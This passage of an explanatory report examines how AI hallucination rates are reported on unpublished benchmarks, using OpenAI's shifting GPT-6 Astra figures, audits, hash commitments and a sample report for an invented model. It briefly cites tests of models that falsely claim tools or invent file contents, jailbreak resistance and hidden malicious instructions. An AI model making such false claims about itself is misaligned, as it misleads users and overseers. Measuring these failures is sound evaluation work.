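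The guide is stricter about records than much of educational testing, which can't publish students' answers so freely. It is weaker on what a score means, because it leaves out how to build an evaluation and interpret the results, whereas the *Standards* start with the interpretation. The guide recommends reporting standard errors or intervals but, unlike Standard 2.1, doesn't call for a statement of which kinds of variation these cover. It also recommends checking a model grader against human labels, but evaluators only "may also consider" calculating the agreement between several graders. To make results comparable, the guide relies on scoring every model the same way, and it offers no method for linking versions with different questions.

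NIST has continued to add drafts. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Public Comments on Initial “Zero Draft” for AI Documentation* (2026) describes one from July 2026 that offers templates for public documentation of AI systems. NIST plans to submit the final version to a standards organisation. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) describes another, from August, that sets out a four-stage method for organisations that want to design their own tests.

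Current reporting is poor. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) covers about 102,000 published results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks. In 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and measure, at least one basic detail needed to repeat the test was missing, such as the temperature or the prompt. For 98.2% of the pairs of model and benchmark, only one organisation had reported a result. Where several had reported the same measure, their results differed by more than 5% about half the time.

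Those figures may overstate the problem. The researchers collected the details largely through software and existing databases, so a blank can mean the database lacks something the developer published. Different settings could also explain many of the disagreements between organisations, but nobody can check this without the missing details.

The researchers propose Evaluation Cards as a remedy. Software combines the available information on the benchmark, the model and the test run into one record, so nobody has to fill in another form. Readers can trace each score back to exactly what was measured. For example, a claim that GPT-5 scored 0.994 on "MATH" leads to the accuracy that Artificial Analysis reported on a particular 500-question version. The card also flags missing settings, incomplete documentation, results that only the developer has reported, and scores that may not be comparable.

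This is more practical than a long checklist, and testers can use it without completing every field. But a card can therefore exist for a benchmark with almost no documentation, and the median benchmark had 10.7% of the fields filled in. None of the card's four signals measures how precise a score is, so a complete card could still describe a hallucination rate without a standard error or any check of the grader.

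## How can a rate be trusted when the questions are unpublished?

Developers have good reason to keep test questions secret, both to keep the answers out of training data and to protect privacy. Questions taken from real conversations may mention someone's illness or employer, and that person may still be recognisable after names are deleted.

Keeping the questions secret also prevents outsiders from checking the reference answers for errors, repeating the test or trying it on other models. OpenAI's launch post for GPT-6 Astra includes columns for four models from Anthropic and Google, but it gives results on its "Internal hallucination benchmark" only for Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol.

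Neither reason for keeping the questions secret applies to the number of questions, the grader or the margin of error. The College Board keeps SAT questions secret but publishes a technical manual. Some AI testers also give the size of their private benchmarks. Artificial Analysis, for instance, lists 120 private tasks for Harvey LAB-AA and 132 for FrontierCode-AA 2.0, a programming test.

### GPT-6 Astra's three hallucination rates

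OpenAI first published the Astra post shortly after 2 p.m. Eastern time on 3 September 2026, then withdrew it and put it back later that afternoon. Forlini, a reporter at Fortune, compared copies of the page in an internet archive:

| Time of the copy | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| 3 September, 2:23 to 3:11 p.m. | 4.2% | 12.2% |
| 3 September, 5:20 p.m. | 2% | 9.4% |
| 4 September, evening | 4.2% | 12.2% |

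The rates were still 4.2% and 12.2% in a copy of OpenAI's post from 10 September.

OpenAI told Forlini that it couldn't say why it had withdrawn the post, but that the reason was unrelated to the benchmark figures. It said most evaluations have "noise within a few percentage points", depending on the exact version of the model, the software around it and the test run. Its fixes were meant to give the best estimate of how the available model performs. Four other measures changed along with the hallucination rate. The revisions during the launch didn't all favour OpenAI, since two Anthropic models gained one to two points on a health benchmark.

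Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, two Stanford researchers, told Forlini that companies can quickly rerun tests under different conditions to get better numbers for their marketing. They also criticised Astra's system card, the technical document that accompanies a release, for giving "barely any details" about the hallucination benchmark and omitting the number of test items. Vincent Sunn Chen of Snorkel AI was less suspicious. He said that model versions, settings and graders often change in the last days before a launch, but that a company that revises a score should report what changed.

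In the same post, OpenAI disclosed some details of another internal test, which asks models to exploit recent software vulnerabilities. GPT-5.6 Sol's score on it went from 5.5% to 11.5% and back to 5.5%. In a footnote, OpenAI gives the number of vulnerabilities (20) and attributes the lower score to a limit of 300 turns per attempt. It had given Forlini a somewhat different explanation, that the 11.5% came from a reasoning level customers couldn't buy. Readers can at least see which condition was in dispute, but OpenAI provides no such footnote for the hallucination rate.

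### What the system card discloses

The short hallucination section of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes one test, which uses de-identified ChatGPT conversations that users of earlier models had flagged for factual errors. OpenAI measured whether the new response contains any error and whether it repeats the flagged one. It reports that Astra makes "substantially fewer factual errors" than GPT-5.6 Sol, especially at the lowest reasoning settings, and is significantly less likely to repeat a flagged error.

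The results are in a chart. The text gives no rates, no number of conversations and no confidence interval, and it doesn't identify the grader or define an error.

The way OpenAI collected the conversations also gives a new model an advantage on the second measure. Suppose a model gets a question wrong half the time. Users flag only the wrong answers, so every flagged conversation contains the error. If the same model answered again, it would repeat the error only half the time and appear to have improved. To separate this effect from real progress, OpenAI would have to rerun the older models that produced the flagged errors and compare Astra's answers with the new ones. The card includes GPT-5.6 Sol for comparison, but OpenAI doesn't say which models produced the flagged errors.

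It isn't clear that the 4.2% comes from this test. The launch post lists it in a table headed "Alignment", next to tests of whether the model gets around restrictions. The post also describes a "capability-hallucination evaluation", which looks for misleading claims about the model's own abilities, such as which tools it can use. OpenAI writes that in one evaluation Astra was three times less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to make inaccurate claims of this kind, which roughly matches the ratio of 12.2% to 4.2%, or 2.9. A rate as low as 4.2% would also be surprising on conversations chosen because they tend to produce errors.

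The 4.2% therefore most likely measures false claims about what the model can do, not false claims about the world. OpenAI doesn't confirm this in the post or the card. If this is right, anyone who quotes the 4.2% as Astra's rate of factual errors is using a result from the wrong test.

OpenAI can report tests more fully than this. Elsewhere in the same card, it gives 95% intervals for five tests of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. It also lists 1,810 attacks in an outside test of hidden malicious instructions. An interval even lets readers estimate a missing item count:

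n ≈ p × (1 − p) × (1.96 / margin)²

GPT-5.5 Thinking, for example, resisted 57.0% of the cybersecurity jailbreaks, with an interval from 51.9% to 62.1%. That margin of 5.1 points means the test had about 360 prompts.

The card also has a dated change log. On 22 September, OpenAI corrected Astra's health scores because of a "misconfiguration" in the original runs. It didn't explain what was misconfigured, but readers know when the scores changed and that the cause was an error in the test rather than a new model.

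### What the missing item count hides

The next table shows what the 4.2% would mean with three different numbers of items. It assumes that the items are independent, that each counts once, and that the grader makes no mistakes:

| Items | Margin for Astra's 4.2% | Wilson interval | Difference from GPT-5.6 Sol, unpaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | ±2.8 points | 2.2% to 7.9% | 2.7 to 13.3 points |
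| 1,000 | ±1.2 points | 3.1% to 5.6% | 5.6 to 10.4 points |
| 5,000 | ±0.6 points | 3.7% to 4.8% | 6.9 to 9.1 points |

Astra's lead over GPT-5.6 Sol would be statistically significant in every row, so the missing question count hardly weakens the claim that Astra does better on this test. The count matters much more for the rate itself, because with 200 questions the result would be compatible with a rate of 7% on new questions of the same kind.

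Rounded percentages can rule out some item counts. If OpenAI ran each model once and counted each item once, the test must have had at least 189 items, because no smaller number gives both 4.2% and 12.2% after rounding. With 189 items, those rates would correspond to 8 and 23 errors.

But this minimum doesn't hold if OpenAI averaged several runs, which it may have done. It evidently did so for the test with 20 vulnerabilities, because it reported 5.5% and a single run could produce only multiples of 5%. The two models would also have different denominators if the rate is a share of claims rather than responses.

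### Could the drop to 2% have been noise?

The margins of error in the table don't show whether a rate from unpublished questions can be trusted, because they describe how much the rate would vary with new questions. In a rerun on the same questions, only the model's answers and the grader's labels could vary.

Results vary most between reruns when every question has the same chance of an error. Even then, on a test of 1,000 questions, Astra's rate would differ by 2.2 points or more in only about 1 in 200 pairs of runs. With 200 questions, it would differ by that much in about 1 in 5 pairs. Real reruns vary less, because models get most questions consistently right or consistently wrong. OpenAI's explanation is therefore plausible only if the test was small, and readers can't tell whether it was.

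A test noisy enough to fall from 4.2% to 2% by chance would rarely return to exactly 4.2% for one model and exactly 12.2% for the other, so OpenAI probably restored the earlier results instead of running the test a third time. Both models' rates had fallen together, by 2.2 and 2.8 points, as they would if someone had changed the grader, the settings or the set of questions.

OpenAI uses the word "noise" to cover changes in the test conditions, such as a different version of the model, as well as chance. A few percentage points may be tolerable for a score near 50%, but they are nearly as large as a hallucination rate of 4.2%.

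### How disclosure has changed

In October 2025, OpenAI was still reporting hallucination rates on SimpleQA, a public benchmark that outsiders could run on other models.

By August 2026, OpenAI had switched to private prompts for its updated GPT-5.6 models, but it described the test in some detail. The test used three sets of prompts: typical ChatGPT conversations that rely heavily on facts, conversations users had flagged, and difficult medical, legal and financial questions. A language model with web access looked for errors, and OpenAI reported both claim-level and response-level rates. GPT-5.6 Sol had roughly 60% fewer errors than GPT-5.5 Instant on all three sets. GPT-5.6 Luna, a smaller model, had over 60% fewer on the medical, legal and financial questions and roughly 30% fewer on the other two sets. OpenAI's description doesn't include the number of prompts in any set.

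A month later, the Astra card covered only the flagged conversations, and its text no longer described the grader. OpenAI used the same test for GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna in an appendix of 22 September. That test is also the only one listed under "Hallucinations" in OpenAI's October update, *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026).

The narrower selection makes the results harder to apply. With three sets, a reader could see that Luna improved twice as much on high-stakes questions as on the others. A reader can't see this pattern in a single set of old failures, which also lacks ordinary questions on which a new model might do worse than the old one.

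Anthropic has disclosed more about at least one private test. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, describes two sets of 500 items that Anthropic used to test whether models misrepresent what they have been given. A model fails if, for example, it claims to have a tool that nobody provided or invents the contents of a missing file. The test resembles OpenAI's capability-hallucination test, but readers can use the number of items to estimate a margin of error. At a rate of 4.2%, the margin for 500 independent items would be about 1.8 percentage points either way.

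Anthropic also made its test of false premises harder, and warned that the new results aren't comparable with those in earlier cards. Mythos Preview rejected the false premise 80.0% of the time, compared with 76.0% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 56.7% for Claude Haiku 4.5. Readers can still compare these models because the new results include the older ones.

Google DeepMind avoids some of these problems with FACTS Grounding, its test of answers based on a document, by publishing 860 of the 1,719 examples and keeping the rest private. Outsiders can see what the tasks are like and run the public half on any model, while the private half offers some protection against memorised answers. The company can publish these examples because people wrote them for the benchmark, but publishing users' conversations would be much harder.

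### Comparing public and private questions

Artificial Analysis also publishes some of the questions in AA-Omniscience. When it introduced version 1.1 in October 2026, it compared the net scores of 86 models on the public and private questions. The correlation was 0.991, and on average the models scored 0.2 points lower on the public questions.

This is good evidence that the public and private sets are about equally hard and rank models similarly. The public questions give readers a fair impression of the private ones, and developers can use the public set to roughly estimate a model's overall score.

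Comparing scores on the public and private questions gives weaker evidence that models haven't memorised the public answers. Artificial Analysis had removed the 600 questions it published with the original version, so the public questions in version 1.1 had presumably not been published before, and the 86 models would have had little or no chance to learn them. The comparison is more useful as a baseline for later models. If a model released in 2027 scores eight points higher on the public questions than on the private ones, memorisation will be a likely explanation.

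Averages and correlations can also hide large differences in individual models' scores. If 4 of the 86 models had gained five points each by memorising answers, the average difference would have moved by only 0.2 points. Such gaps are possible even with a correlation of 0.991, because the models' scores vary so widely. If the scores had a standard deviation of 30 points on each set, the gap between a model's two scores would typically be about 4 points, and for one model in 20 it would be more than 8. Artificial Analysis plots the models' scores on both sets, which is more informative than the correlation alone.

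The comparison can't reveal errors common to both sets. If both have the same share of faulty answers in the answer key, or the grader is too strict with both, the scores will agree but both will be wrong. Hallucination rates can still differ when net scores are close, because they depend on how often a model abstains.

### Tests on data the developer never sees

In July 2026, NIST started a testing programme called Artificial Intelligence Technology Evaluation (AITE), described in PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*. Researchers and other experts give NIST original datasets, and NIST tests leading models on them and reports how the models compare. Developers can also submit a model to be tested on the growing collection. Participation is voluntary, and NIST withholds the datasets from developers to prevent training on them.

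A developer that writes, runs and reports its own secret test can adjust any part of it. Under AITE, the developer controls neither the questions nor the scoring, and the same criteria apply to all competing models. This would fill the blank columns in OpenAI's table.

AITE doesn't yet offer a hallucination rate. It starts with models that process both images and text, in quantum science, genomics and public safety video, and NIST plans to add language tasks later. The first of four phases accepts only a few outside models and tasks. NIST warns against assuming that results on so few datasets predict performance in real use, and says that publishing a result doesn't amount to government approval.

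The public still can't see the questions in such a programme, so it has to trust NIST and the people who supplied the data. A supplier who also works for a developer could leak the questions to it, so NIST would need to know about such ties.

Unpublished questions can still reach the developer. When an outside tester runs a model on the developer's servers, the questions are sent there too. OpenAI offers some customers Zero Data Retention, under which it doesn't store their data. Testers with secret questions should use an arrangement like this where they can. They should also write some new questions for each round and check whether models do better on the old ones.

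### What an outside auditor can check

An audit suits questions that can't leave the company, such as users' conversations. The auditor signs a confidentiality agreement, examines the material on the company's own computers and publishes only the findings. To be useful for a hallucination rate, an audit should at least:

- count the items and recalculate the rate from the stored responses and labels
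- recheck the answer key for a random sample of items
- have people relabel a random sample of responses, including ones the grader accepted
- search the training data for the questions or close copies of them
- list every run of the test, including those the developer didn't report

The auditor should publish the number of items checked and the number found faulty, because readers can't calculate an error rate from a verdict alone, such as "the benchmark is of high quality." If the auditor reports 4 faulty answers in a random sample of 200 items, readers can calculate an error rate of 2%, with an interval from 0.8% to 5.0%.

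Developers usually choose and pay their auditors, which gives auditors a reason to be lenient. Even an honest auditor can miss a problem if the developer shares only a summary or a selection of the files. The report should therefore state who paid, who chose the samples and what the auditor was not allowed to see.

A developer can also release sample questions, which costs less than an audit. The sample has to be random, because a developer that picks the examples will tend to choose clear questions with solid answers. Even with a random sample, if 50 released questions have no faulty reference answers, up to about 6% of the reference answers in the whole set could still be faulty, by the rule of three.

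### Committing to a secret test in advance

A developer can prove, without revealing its questions, that it didn't change them after seeing the results. The proof uses a cryptographic hash, a short code that a program calculates from a file. SHA-256, a common method, produces a 64-character code. Changing a single letter in the file changes the code completely, and nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same code or to reconstruct a long, unpredictable file from its code.

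For a benchmark with 1,000 questions, it could work like this:

1. Before the test, the developer puts each question in its own file, together with its reference answer and a long random string. It publishes the hashes of all 1,000 files, as well as a hash of the grading instructions and the analysis plan.
2. The developer runs the test. It publishes the hallucination rate and a hash for each response with its label, again with a random string.
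3. A later public lottery draw selects 50 of the questions, so neither the developer nor its critics can choose them.
4. The developer releases the 50 questions with their answers, responses and labels. Anyone can recalculate the hashes and compare them with the published ones.

Without the random strings, someone could guess a question and its answer, calculate the hash and check whether it was on the list.

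The list of hashes also shows the number of questions without revealing them. If the developer replaced 50 of the 1,000 questions after publishing the list, a random check of 50 questions would include at least one replacement 93% of the time. If OpenAI had published such a list for its hallucination benchmark, readers could have asked the company to show whether the 4.2% and the 2% came from the same questions.

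A hash proves only that a file hasn't changed. The questions may still be too easy, the answers wrong or the grader biased, and the developer may have trained the model on all the questions before publishing the list. The developer could also commit to 20 tests and report only the one with the lowest rate, so the commitments need to be in a public register that shows how many there were. Released questions can't be reused, so the developer has to replace them before the next test. If the test uses private conversations, the auditor can check the selected files on the public's behalf.

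These methods work best together. The hashes fix the questions in advance, an auditor checks that they are sound, and a random public sample shows readers what they are like. A small developer may not be able to afford the audit, but it can publish the hashes and the item count at little or no cost.

### A model report for a secret benchmark

The following report is for an invented model, Model M, and an invented benchmark of questions people ask a chatbot. It fits on about a page and reveals only the 100 questions chosen for release.

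| Item of the report | Entry |
|---|---|
| Result | Model M answers 4.7% of questions falsely. The 95% interval, for new questions of the same kind, is 3.7% to 5.7%. |
| Intended use | Short factual questions in English, without web search. The result is not evidence about long answers or summaries of documents. |
| Population | 1.2 million factual questions from September 2026, excluding the 18% of users who opted out of data collection |
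| Questions | 2,000, each from a different user. Random draw of 2,310, minus 190 with no checkable answer and 120 with personal details that editors could not remove |
| Answer key | An outside auditor rechecked 300 random questions and found 3 faulty answers (1.0%, interval 0.3% to 2.9%). |
| Conditions | Model version of 2 November 2026, tested 9–11 November; medium reasoning effort, no tools, one turn, with an instruction to decline if unsure |
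| Grader's labels | 1,650 correct, 90 incorrect, 260 abstentions |
| Human check | Two people independently labelled 1,150 responses: all 90 marked incorrect, all 260 abstentions and a random 800 marked correct. Their kappa was 0.81 before discussion. |
| Grader's errors | 12 of the 90 "incorrect" answers were sound, 8 of the 800 "correct" answers were false, and no abstention contained a false answer. Estimated detection rate 83%, false-alarm rate 0.6% |
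| Corrected count | 78 + 1,650 × 8/800 = 94.5 false answers in 2,000 |
| Other denominators | 5.4% of attempted questions; 27% of questions not answered correctly |
| Repeated runs | The grader marked 4.5%, 4.3% and 4.8% of answers incorrect in three runs on the same questions. The result uses the first run, as planned. |
| Comparison | The previous model, with the same questions and checks, had a rate of 7.1%. The paired difference is 2.4 points (interval 1.1 to 3.7). |
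| Selection | 1 version of Model M, 1 prompt and 1 reasoning setting tried on these questions |
| Commitment | 2,000 hashes published on 6 November, three days before testing began; 1 test in the public register |
| Released questions | 100, chosen by a lottery draw. The grader marked 5 of these answers incorrect (5.0%), and 85 of the other 1,900 (4.5%). |
| Revisions | 24 November: rate changed from 4.6% to 4.7% after the labellers corrected 2 labels. Questions, model and settings unchanged |
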